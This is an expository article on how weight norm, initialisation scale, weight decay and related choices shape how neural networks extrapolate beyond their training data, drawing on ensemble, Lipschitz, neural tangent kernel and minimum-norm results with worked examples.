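# Weight norm and how neural networks extrapolate away from their training data

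## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions, most of which are called weights. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The examples cover only some of the inputs the network could receive, and they do little to determine its outputs on the rest. How the network extrapolates to those other inputs depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the training rule. Researchers disagree about whether large weights also keep outputs varied in regions without data, and whether small weights flatten the outputs there.

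The case for large weights comes from work on ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately on the same task. Disagreement between the networks serves as a measure of uncertainty. According to de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, the networks disagree more reliably away from the training data if their weights are as large as an acceptable training error allows. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reported a seemingly opposite tendency. In their image and text experiments, outputs usually grew more alike and drifted towards a constant as inputs moved away from the training data. Their theoretical explanation starts from the fact that training favours solutions with small weights. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025),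 in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied a different design choice, layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to mean zero and unit variance for each input. They proved that using it once keeps the expected output of a very wide network bounded everywhere.

The three claims are about different quantities: how much networks disagree at one input, how much one network's outputs differ across several inputs, and how large an output is. "Large weights" also has more than one meaning.

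### Networks and training

A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of further adjustable numbers b, the biases, and passes each result through an activation function. The activation function in most of the theory is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with three weight layers and no biases computes

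f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)).

Each row of a weight matrix, with its bias, forms one neuron. The smallest useful network has a single hidden neuron, f(x) = c·ReLU(ax + b), and several examples below use it.

The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, for instance as an average squared error. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it most. If a weight has no effect on any training output, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent on this loss never changes it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training inputs, such as a heavily blurred photograph for a network trained on sharp ones, or x = 12 for one trained only on inputs below 10.

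### Weight norm

Weight norm means the size of the weights. For a whole network, it is usually the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The same formula applied to one layer's weight matrix gives that layer's Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and equals its largest singular value (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

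The Frobenius and spectral norms can differ widely. The 100 × 100 identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, while its Frobenius norm is 10. A 100 × 100 matrix with 0.1 in every entry also has Frobenius norm 10, but it stretches some vectors tenfold, so its spectral norm is 10. The sum of squares that a rule might shrink has the same value for both matrices, although only the second can amplify differences between inputs.

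### Three output quantities

Variability across inputs describes one network. Take N OOD inputs, record the network's output at each, and compute the variance:

(1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − mean of f over the inputs)².

Variability across networks describes a group of networks at a single input x. For M networks it is

(1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − mean over the networks at x)².

Output magnitude is |f(x)|, or the length of the output vector if the network has several outputs. Two networks, A and B, and two OOD inputs are enough to show how the three differ.

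| Case | A at x₁ and x₂ | B at x₁ and x₂ | Variability across inputs | Variability across networks | Output magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same varying function | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Two different constants | 5, 5 | −5, −5 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| One shared constant | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both networks compute the same varying function, each separates the two inputs sharply, but the ensemble shows no uncertainty because its members agree. Networks can also, in principle, drift to constants and still disagree strongly, since two networks that output different constants ignore their inputs but give the ensemble high uncertainty. This is harder if the constant is the optimal constant solution (OCS) identified by Kang and colleagues, which is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. The OCS depends only on the loss and the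 training labels, so ensemble members that all drifted fully to it would agree.

If no output exceeds B in magnitude, neither kind of variance can exceed B². But magnitude sets no lower limit on either variance, as the example of the shared constant shows. A bound on the average output is weaker than a bound on magnitude. In the example with two different constants, the average over the networks is zero at both inputs, although each network's output has magnitude 5. This distinction matters because the theorem of Ziomek and colleagues bounds an average over random starting weights.

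### Multiplying all the weights

For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z). Suppose a bias-free ReLU network has L weight layers and someone multiplies every weight by a. The first layer's output grows by a factor of a. The second layer receives an input that is a times larger and multiplies it by weights that are a times larger, so its output grows by a². After L layers,

f(aW; x) = aᴸ f(W; x).

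Networks with this property are homogeneous. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network multiplies every output by 8, and both variances by 64.

The multiplication applies to the training inputs too, so a network that fitted its regression targets before no longer fits them, and the ratio of its variance on OOD inputs to its variance on training inputs doesn't change. *Theory IIIb* (2018) makes the same point by factorising the output into the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and the output of the same network with every layer scaled to norm 1. The layer norms of a bias-free ReLU network therefore contribute one overall multiplier, while the relative sizes and signs of the weights within each layer determine which inputs get high or low outputs. Weight norm can affect this pattern only by changing which weights training finds. With biases, the simple rule holds only if the bias of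 layer k is multiplied by aᵏ.

Homogeneity also means that, in the theory behind drift to a constant, a "small norm" is small relative to the network's margin on the training points and can be large in absolute terms. Kang and colleagues rely on earlier results about homogeneous classifiers trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. According to those results, training tends towards a solution with the smallest norm among those that classify every training point with a given margin. The margin is held fixed only for this comparison. Once a classifier has every training point right, larger weights push its outputs further in the correct direction and reduce the exponential loss, so the actual norm can keep growing while the proportions between the weights settle.

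### The same function with a different norm

Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged at every input, because the factor of 10 passes through the ReLU and cancels. For example, f(x) = c·ReLU(ax) computes ReLU(x) both when a = c = 1 and when a = 10 and c = 0.1, but the weight norm is 1.41 in the first case and 10.0 in the second. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) describes the same rescaling for a single neuron, whose incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by any positive factor if its outgoing weights are divided by that factor.

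Any network of this kind with a working hidden neuron therefore has copies of arbitrarily large norm. That includes networks whose outputs barely vary, so a large norm alone cannot guarantee varied outputs. A small norm does restrict the function, because if the product ac must equal some positive number p, then a² + c² is at least 2p, with equality when a = c.

The symmetry can mislead methods that read uncertainty from weights. The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around a network's trained weights and reads uncertainty from the spread of outputs that this distribution implies. In its common form, the method also chooses from the training data a prior precision, which sets how strongly it expects weights to lie near zero. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, derived that choice exactly for c·ReLU(ax):

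λ = ½(−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ)),

where q = a² + c² and κ is the sum of the squared training inputs divided by the noise variance. With κ = 1, the balanced copy (q = 2) gets λ = 0.41 and the lopsided copy (q ≈ 100) gets λ = 0.01. Carrying these values through their formula for predictive variance gives 0.83 at x = 1 for the balanced copy and 1.00 for the lopsided one. The gap is modest here, but the two networks are the same function and ought to have no gap at all.

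### The Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest K for which the change in output never exceeds K times the change in input. It is the function's steepest slope. For a ReLU network an upper bound follows layer by layer. Two inputs pass through a layer, the bias cancels from their difference, and the weight matrix stretches that difference by at most its spectral norm. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Hence, in Luo and colleagues' statement of the result,

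‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂ × ‖u − v‖,

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. If three layers have spectral norms 2, 3 and 0.5, the product is 3, and two inputs at distance 4 cannot produce outputs more than 12 apart.

A small product of spectral norms limits all three output quantities. Let K be the product, and suppose a network gives the right answer at a training point. At distance D from that point, its output lies within KD of that answer, which limits magnitude and variability across inputs. Two such networks can differ by at most 2KD there, which limits disagreement. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) derives a related upper bound on the variance between networks trained from different random seeds, but leaves a matching lower bound as an open problem. Small individual weights are also enough to limit the slope.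 *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the product of spectral norms is at most a power of the largest single weight times a factor that depends on the layer widths.

A large product of spectral norms doesn't imply a steep function, because the product is only an upper bound on the slope. For example, a network with two inputs might compute 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + 10·ReLU(0.1x₂), which equals ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Its steepest slope is about 1.4, but the product of its spectral norms is about 100. Replacing both 0.1s with zeros makes the output 0 for every input but leaves the product at 100.

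Trained networks show similar gaps. For a small classifier with two inputs, Khromov and Singh computed a bound of 389, but the steepest slope they found at a million points sampled across the input region was about 144. For ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, the bound exceeded the steepest slope on sampled data by about 40 orders of magnitude. Computing the exact constant is impractical for large networks because the problem is NP-hard in general, as *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes. The product remains popular because it is easy to compute, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a weakness, which is that it doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. The result does not apply to standard transformers, the architecture behind current language models.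 Their attention layers multiply functions of the input together, and Luo and colleagues point out that such layers usually have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

### Ways of changing the norm

Researchers change weight norm in at least five ways, and a single neuron is enough to show how their effects differ. Suppose a network contains the term c·ReLU(x − 10), every training input lies below 10, and training adjusts only c. The term is zero on all the training data, so the gradient of the loss with respect to c is zero. At the OOD input x = 12, the term contributes 2c, which is 1 if c starts at 0.5.

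- Initialisation scale is the typical size of the random starting weights. A start ten times larger makes the contribution 10, and plain gradient descent leaves it there.
- Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a factor of 0.9999 per step, 50,000 steps reduce the contribution to about 0.007.
- Anti-regularisation adds a training term that rewards large weights. De Mathelin and colleagues use the average of log θ² over all weights θ, and switch the term off whenever the training loss rises above a chosen threshold. Since c does not affect the loss, it grows for as long as the term is on.
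- A hard constraint forbids weights beyond some limit. The usual version caps every layer's spectral norm at 1, which makes the steepest slope of the whole network at most 1. Here it holds the contribution to 2 or less, whatever the start.
- Rescaling after training multiplies the finished weights. Uniform rescaling changes the outputs on the training data as well, and the compensated kind, between neighbouring layers, changes no output anywhere.

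The methods also differ in how they affect the fit. A network with slope at most 1 cannot match data that rise with slope 3. De Mathelin and colleagues warn that networks with widely spread starting weights may not converge to an accurate fit, so their own method enlarges the weights only after the loss is acceptable. The starting scale also does not determine the final scale. In Khromov and Singh's experiments, the product of spectral norms grew 66-fold during training in a network with 256 hidden neurons and tenfold in one with 65,536.

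The effect of compensated rescaling depends on when it is applied. Rescaling a finished network does not change its outputs. Rescaling before training leaves the starting function unchanged but alters the gradients, so training generally follows a different path. Lebeurrier and colleagues used this effect to speed up training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With suitably rescaled starting weights, a network reached the baseline's accuracy in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data.

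## Linear models, random networks and very wide networks

The neuron c·ReLU(x − 10) in the example above kept its starting weight because no training input activated it. A linear model with an unused input behaves the same way, and is simple enough to work through all of its training by hand.

### A linear model with an unused input

The model is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. The gradient with respect to w₂ is therefore always zero, so gradient descent fits w₁ but leaves w₂ at its starting value.

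Suppose the training targets follow y = 2x₁. Every trained copy of the model ends with w₁ = 2, and at the OOD input (0, 3) it outputs 3w₂. If the starting values of w₂ have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the outputs at (0, 3) have a standard deviation of 0.3 across random starts. If the starting standard deviation is 1, the outputs have a standard deviation of 3. w₂ also determines how much a single copy's output varies across inputs. A copy with w₂ = 1 outputs 3 at (0, 3) and −3 at (0, −3), while a copy with w₂ = 0.1 outputs 0.3 and −0.3. Larger starting weights increase both kinds of variability here without changing the training error.

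The disagreement between copies is a reasonable warning signal, since it is zero on the training data and grows in proportion to |x₂|. The outputs are arbitrary, though, because the sign and size of w₂ are drawn at random. If the true coefficient of x₂ is v, the expected squared error of one copy at (0, 3) is 9v² + 9σ², where σ is the starting standard deviation of w₂, so raising σ makes a single copy less accurate on average, whatever v is. The spread of an ensemble matches the error of its average prediction only if σ is about as large as |v|, and the training data contain no information about v.

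Weight decay removes the disagreement by shrinking w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, each step multiplies w₂ by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999. After 5,000 steps, about 0.7% of the starting value remains, so a spread of 3 at (0, 3) falls to 0.02. Decay barely worsens the fit. If the training values of x₁ have a mean square of 1 and the loss is half the mean squared error, w₁ settles at 2/1.01, or about 1.98, rather than 2. Anti-regularisation would enlarge w₂.

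The decayed model's output still varies with x₁. It is about 20 at (10, 0) and −20 at (−10, 0), even if every training input had x₁ between −2 and 2. All copies give nearly the same outputs at those two inputs, so the output varies widely across inputs but hardly at all across networks.

### The minimum-norm solution

Every weight pair (2, w₂) fits the training data exactly. The pair's norm is √(4 + w₂²), which is smallest at (2, 0), the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent reaches this solution without weight decay if it starts from zero, because each step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, and x₂ is zero in all of those inputs.

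From any other start, gradient descent on the squared error ends at the exact fit closest to that start. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs, assumed linearly independent, and let y be the list of targets. The final weights are

w = w(0) + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw(0)).

The last bracket contains the starting model's errors on the training inputs, and the rest of the term converts them into the smallest change in weights that corrects them. Starting from w(0) = 0 gives the minimum-norm solution. With weak weight decay, training ends close to that solution from any starting weights if it runs long enough.

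The direction that the data leave undetermined may combine several input variables. Suppose the only training example is (1, 1) with target 2, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit. The minimum-norm solution is (1, 1). It outputs 0 at (3, −3), which is at right angles to the training input, but 3 at (3, 0), which is also unlike the training input. Gradient descent from (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1.5, 0.5) and outputs 3 at (3, −3). Minimizing the norm removes the effect of only the part of an input that is at right angles to all the training inputs. Along directions the data cover, the model extrapolates in a straight line.

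### Random networks before training

Each layer of a deep network applies its weights to the previous layer's output, so the effect of weight size on the differences between inputs can compound. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out this effect for untrained networks with random weights. Each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the previous layer. Dividing by N keeps the total input to a neuron at a similar size in narrow and wide layers. Below, "weight variance" refers to σ_w². The biases have variance σ_b².

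Two numbers describe how activations change from layer to layer. The activation size q is the average squared input to the neurons of a layer. The correlation c compares the activations that two inputs produce, and is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In wide layers, both numbers follow fixed rules and hardly depend on the random draw of the weights.

For tanh, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1, Poole and colleagues found an ordered phase and a chaotic phase. The boundary depends on a stretch factor,

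χ = σ_w² × average of tanh′(√q·z)²,

where tanh′ is the slope of tanh and z is a standard normal random number. This factor is the typical growth, over one layer, of the squared difference between two nearby inputs. If χ is below 1, differences shrink and all inputs converge on the same activations as they pass through the layers. If χ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart. At a fixed bias variance, raising the weight variance takes the network from the ordered phase into the chaotic one.

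Inputs separate in the chaotic phase because large weights amplify the differences between them, while tanh keeps each activation between −1 and +1, so the amplified differences have to change the direction of the activation vectors. With extremely large weights and no biases, nearly every neuron sits at +1 or −1, and the rule for the correlation reduces to c_next = (2/π)·arcsin(c). Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.99 then have correlations of 0.91, 0.73, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.23 after successive layers. With small weights, the biases dominate, and since they are the same for every input, they make the activations more similar.

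Simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer and σ_b = 0.3 matched these rules closely. Activation sizes settled within about 4 layers and correlations within about 20. Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through the network. The circle contracted towards a point in the ordered phase and became a tangled curve in the chaotic phase, whose curvature grew exponentially with depth. Outputs in the chaotic phase vary a great deal across inputs, but this variety is of little help for prediction because a deep chaotic network can give two similar inputs unrelated outputs.

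ReLU has no ceiling, and the result is different. It sets half of a symmetric bell curve to zero, so the average of ReLU(√q·z)² is q/2. Without biases, each layer therefore multiplies the activation size by σ_w²/2. Putting ReLU into Poole and colleagues' rule for the correlation gives

c_next = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π,

which doesn't contain the weight variance at all. The table follows two inputs of equal length that start at right angles, over 20 layers of this kind.

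| Weight variance | Activation size, relative to start | Correlation | Squared distance between the two, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2.2 | 6.7 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Increasing the value from 1.8 to 2.2 makes both the squared activations and the squared distance between the two inputs 55 times larger, so the activations are as similar relative to their size as before. Even at 2.2, the layers bring the two inputs closer together than they were at the start.

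The same numbers apply to the output of a random network. If the activation size starts at 1, outputs at variance 2.2 have a standard deviation of about 2.6 across networks, while one network's outputs at the two inputs typically differ by about 0.8. At variance 1.8 the figures are 0.35 and 0.11. In both cases each network gives nearly the same output for inputs of equal length, but that output varies between networks, much like the two different constants in the earlier table. Larger weights increase the output magnitude and both variances together, but they don't make the function more intricate.

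### Very wide networks after training

Training a very wide network removes its random starting function at the training inputs but leaves much of it elsewhere. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derived the network's final output in closed form in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*.

Their derivation relies on how little each weight moves. When Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits, the relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell in proportion to 1/√width, and the change in the middle layers fell in proportion to 1/width. For such small moves a straight-line approximation is accurate:

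f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

Here f₀ is the starting function, θ₀ the starting weights, θ the current weights and ∇f₀(x) the list of slopes of the output at x with respect to every weight. This is a linear model again, with ∇f₀(x) in the place of the input. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the dot product of two such lists,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′).

The neural tangent kernel between two inputs x and x′ is large if a change of weights that raises the output at x also raises it at x′. As the network's width grows, the kernel stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant during training.

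The formula for the closest exact fit then carries over. For a network trained to convergence on squared error, with training inputs X and targets Y,

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

The last bracket contains the residuals, the starting function's errors at the training inputs. The part in front of the bracket is kernel regression, which spreads the corrections to other inputs according to their similarity to the training inputs.

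With a single training input u and target t, the formula becomes f(x) = f₀(x) + k·(t − f₀(u)), where k = Θ(x, u)/Θ(u, u). At x = u, k is 1 and the output is t. Where k is 0, training doesn't change the output. In the linear model, the kernel Θ is the dot product of the inputs, so with the training input (1, 0), k is 0 at (0, 3) and the output there is 3w₂, as found earlier.

The residuals must use the starting function at the training inputs, as they do in Lee and colleagues' formula. Ziomek and colleagues instead evaluate it at the test input inside the bracket in their main text, as do Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) in an appendix of *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*. This does not change the average over random starts, because the starting function averages to zero, and the theorem of Ziomek and colleagues concerns only that average. It does change the spread.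 In the linear model with training input (1, 0) and target 2, k equals 1 at the test input (1, 3). The correct formula gives 2 + 3w₂ there, so networks with different starting values of w₂ disagree. In the printed version, the starting function cancels and every network outputs exactly 2.

### Scaling the starting weights

The effect of initialisation scale becomes clear once the solution is split into two parts. Write Q(x) for Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹. Then f(x) = m(x) + r(x), with

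m(x) = Q(x)Y and r(x) = f₀(x) − Q(x)f₀(X).

For a given dataset and architecture, the function m is the same for every infinitely wide network. The function r is random and equals zero at every training input. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) makes the same distinction when it states that the NTK alone describes only the mean learned function.

Multiplying all starting weights of a bias-free ReLU network with L weight layers by a multiplies the starting function by aᴸ at every input, because the network is homogeneous. The function's slope with respect to any one weight is multiplied by aᴸ⁻¹, so the kernel is multiplied by a²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ for every pair of inputs. The kernel appears in Q once directly and once inverted, so this factor cancels. Hence m stays the same and r is multiplied by aᴸ. For a = 2 and L = 3, the mean prediction is unchanged and the standard deviation across networks is 8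 times larger.

The random part r(x) also varies from input to input, so larger initial weights make a single network's outputs more varied away from the data. This extra variation is no more informative than w₂ was in the linear model. One network's expected squared error at x is (m(x) − true value)² plus the variance of r(x), and scaling up the initial weights increases only the second term. Averaging the outputs of many networks removes r and leaves m.

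The scaling multiplies the ensemble's variance by the same factor at every input, so inputs keep their order from least to most disagreement. Flagging the 5% of inputs with the most disagreement picks out the same ones at a = 1 and a = 2. Only the size of the reported uncertainty changes, which matters if a user reads it as an expected error.

The derivation depends on three conditions. All layers must grow by the same factor, since otherwise their shares in the kernel change, which can change m. Training must run to convergence, because a larger kernel fits the data faster at a given learning rate, so two networks stopped after the same number of steps would be at different stages of fitting. There must also be no penalty on the weights.

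Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, studied a penalty on distance from the starting weights, ½β‖θ − θ₀‖². The solution keeps its form, except that Θ(X, X) + βI replaces Θ(X, X), where I is the identity matrix. In Bayesian terms, β acts as noise in the targets and f₀ as the prior mean. The scale factor no longer cancels, so larger starting weights have the same effect on the mean as a smaller β.

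This penalty leaves the starting function in the solution. In the linear model, it keeps w₂ at its starting value, whereas ordinary weight decay would shrink it to zero. The point a penalty pulls the weights towards therefore matters as much as the penalty's strength. In a deep network, long training with ordinary weight decay moves the weights far from their starting values, so the straight-line approximation no longer applies.

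### Does the starting function help to detect unfamiliar inputs?

Real networks have finite width, so their kernels also differ from one random start to another. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separated this kernel noise from the noise of the starting function. They isolated kernel noise by subtracting each network's starting function before training, and function noise by giving all networks the same starting weights and adding a different fixed random function to each.

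In their analysis, the kernel's contributions to the variance shrink as 1/width, while the starting function's contribution persists at infinite width. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) proves that disagreement vanishes as a number N grows, assuming that the starting weights have variance 1/N and that the prediction's sensitivity to the weights grows more slowly than √N. Infinitely wide networks of the kind Lee and colleagues analysed keep a positive spread, so they cannot meet both assumptions, and the theorem does not apply to them.

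Kobayashi and colleagues first trained 300 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, on a problem with two input variables and training points arranged in a star. The variance from the starting function followed the distance to the training points, and the variance from the kernel followed the angle to them. This fits the linear model, where disagreement also grew with distance in the unused direction.

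They then used disagreement to tell unfamiliar images from ordinary test images. The scores below give the probability that a random unfamiliar image produces more disagreement than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. All the networks were small and had 1,000 training images. One group was trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), with clothing (Fashion-MNIST) as the unfamiliar images. The other was trained on everyday objects (CIFAR-10), with either photographs of scenes (LSUN) or house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images.

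| Source of disagreement | Digits vs clothing | Objects vs scenes | Objects vs house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.971 | 0.789 | 0.516 |
| Kernel only | 0.937 | 0.691 | 0.562 |
| Starting function only | 0.978 | 0.758 | 0.509 |

Removing the starting function made detection worse in two of these comparisons. It helped slightly with house numbers, where all three ensembles performed close to chance. Kobayashi and colleagues report that subtracting the starting function from a larger image network (WideResNet 28-10), trained on all of CIFAR-10, improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets, although they used a lenient threshold of p < 0.2 to count improvements. The random part of the output therefore helps detection for some pairs of datasets and hurts it for others. These experiments removed the starting function rather than varying its scale, so they don't test the factor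 aᴸ.

### Lazy training and feature learning

The NTK solution holds only while the kernel stays nearly constant during training, a regime called lazy training. In the feature-learning regime, the kernel changes, and the network learns to treat inputs as similar or different in ways that suit the task.

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, moved between the regimes by training α·[f(x) − f₀(x)], where α is an adjustable output scale. The output has to change by about 1 to fit the labels. If α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough and the straight-line approximation holds, but if α is small, the weights must move far. In their experiments, the boundary between the regimes was at an α of about 1/√width.

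Atanasov and colleagues note that multiplying every layer's weights by σ in a bias-free ReLU network with L layers scales the output by σᴸ, so initialisation scale has the same effect as α. At a width of 1,000, 1/√width is about 0.03. A network with three weight layers reaches that output scale when its weights start at roughly a third of the standard size. By this order-of-magnitude estimate, moderately small weights can put a network outside the range where the derivation holds.

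A single neuron shows why a formula that freezes the kernel at its starting value cannot describe this kind of training. Let f(x) = c·ReLU(ax) start at a = c = 0.1, and train it by gradient flow to output 2 at x = 1, which it reaches at a = c = √2. The kernel at x = 1 is a² + c², so it rises 200-fold, from 0.02 to 4. Starting from 0.01 would give the same final weights, because the target determines them. In a network with many neurons, those that suit the task grow most, so the kernel changes in shape as well as size. The cancellation in Q then fails, and both the mean and the spread depend on the path training takes.

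Disagreement may shrink more slowly at small scale than aᴸ implies. Atanasov and colleagues argue that, as σ goes to zero, the variance of the trained prediction across random initializations is at most of order σ. For three weight layers, the variance would fall 64-fold each time σ halves under the lazy formula, whereas their bound only halves.

Their experiments agree with the general direction. They trained ReLU networks on polynomial functions of ten input variables, with output scales from 0.1 to 20, equivalent to multiplying each layer of a three-layer network by about 0.46 to 2.7. For each setting, they trained from 20 random starts on each of 20 training sets. At every training set size, averaging over starts removed a smaller share of the test error when the scale was small, so disagreement between starts accounted for less of the error. In wide image networks, too, averaging helped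 lazy networks more than feature-learning ones.

The results from Atanasov and colleagues are weaker support for the aᴸ rule than they appear. Atanasov and colleagues subtracted the starting function before training, which removes the term that grows by aᴸ. The remaining disagreement came from differences between the networks' kernels. The test inputs also came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the results concern error between the training points, not extrapolation.

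Geiger and colleagues varied α over a much wider range, 11 orders of magnitude. Their main networks had three hidden layers and sorted pictures of clothing into two groups. They trained from 20 random starts per setting to measure the variance. When they held α·√width fixed, the variance fell as 1/width in both regimes. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) gives the same rate for feature-learning networks.

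The trend reversed at the smallest scales. When α·√width fell below about 0.0001, the variance between networks rose sharply and the test error rose with it. Geiger and colleagues did not explain this. The result is evidence against the rule that smaller starts always produce more agreement, though the experiment again used ordinary test images and subtracted the starting function.

They also tried training without the subtraction, which is the case the aᴸ rule describes. The results did not change for α of about 1 or less, but training failed to converge for α far above 1. Training has to cancel a large starting function at every training input before the network fits anything, and de Mathelin and colleagues gave a similar warning about widely spread starting weights. Training may therefore fail before the starting weights are large enough to produce the very large spreads that the formula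 allows.

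## ReLU networks beyond the last data point

In the linear model, weight decay removed the response to the unused input but kept the trend along the direction the data cover. A network with one input has only that direction, so it extrapolates to the left of the smallest training input and to the right of the largest. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, an exact formula gives how large the weights must be for each possible continuation. According to this formula, the smallest weights that fit the data often produce a sloping line in these regions.

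### What a function costs in weights

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, considered networks with as many hidden neurons as they need. They measured a network by half the sum of its squared weights, leaving out the biases. The cost of a function f is the smallest value with which any such network can represent it or come arbitrarily close to it. They proved that

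cost(f) = max(total change of slope, |slope at the far left + slope at the far right|).

The total change of slope of a function made of straight pieces is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at its kinks. For a smooth function, it is the integral of |f″(x)|.

The formula follows from what a single neuron c·ReLU(ax + b) can do. Balancing its two weights, as in the earlier rescaling example, reduces ½(a² + c²) to |ac|, which becomes |c| when we rescale so that |a| = 1. A right-facing neuron c·ReLU(x − t) then has slope 0 to the left of t and slope c to the right, while a left-facing neuron c·ReLU(t − x) has slope −c to the left and 0 to the right. Both change the slope by c at t, so the sum of |c| over all neurons is at least the total size of the network's kinks, which is the first number in the formula. The second number arises because only right-facing neurons contribute to the slope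 at the far right and only left-facing ones to the slope at the far left, so the two end slopes together cannot exceed the same sum.

A weight norm equal to the larger of the two numbers is also enough. A network can build a kink from either kind of neuron, or from a mixture, with the same weight norm, and the choice changes the end slopes without changing the kink. If that leaves too little slope, pairs such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x add more without adding a kink. The function f(x) = x therefore needs a norm of 2 even though it has no kink, while ReLU(x) needs only 1. Adding a constant to the function doesn't increase the norm, because the output has its own bias.

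### Three training points

The table compares three functions that exactly fit the training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The line through the first two points has slope 1, and the line through the last two has slope 0.

| Behaviour outside the data | Slopes, left to right | Total change of slope | Absolute sum of end slopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight continuation on both sides | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
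| Flat to the left of 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slope 5 to the right of 2 | 1, 0, 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Continuing in a straight line beyond the data gives the smallest weight norm, and here it is the only fit with a norm of 1. A single neuron can produce this fit with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output is −10 at x = −10 and −100 at x = −100, but it stays at 1 for every x above 1. A network with the smallest possible weight norm can therefore have an output that is unbounded and varies strongly across inputs on one side of the data, but is constant on the other. The output does not vary across networks on either side, because all networks that reach the minimum norm compute the same function.

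Larger weights allow other continuations. At the minimum cost, the output at x = 12 must be 1, but with a cost of up to 6 it can be anywhere between −49 and 51. Larger weights don't have to change the function, though, because scaling one layer up and the other down to compensate can raise the norm without changing any output. A large norm therefore permits steep or flat extrapolation here, and which one a network shows depends on how training reached that norm.

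The minimum-norm fit does not always continue both trends. Let V be the total change of slope between the data points, and let S be the absolute sum of the first and last slopes. If V is at least S, which is always true when the two edge slopes have opposite signs, bending outside the data can only increase the norm, so both trends continue. If V is smaller than S, the second number in the formula is larger, and a network lowers its norm by reducing the edge slopes by (S − V)/2 in total.

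The simplest case is two points on a line, (0, 0) and (1, 1), where V = 0 and S = 2. The straight line has norm 2, while ReLU(x), which is flat to the left of 0, has norm 1. So does 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat on the right, and so does a function whose slope falls to ½ on each side. The bend can lie at any distance beyond the data, because biases don't count towards the norm. Flattening both sides completely brings the norm back to 2. A small norm therefore favours some flattening but does not determine on which side or how far out, so networks with the same minimum norm can extrapolate differently.

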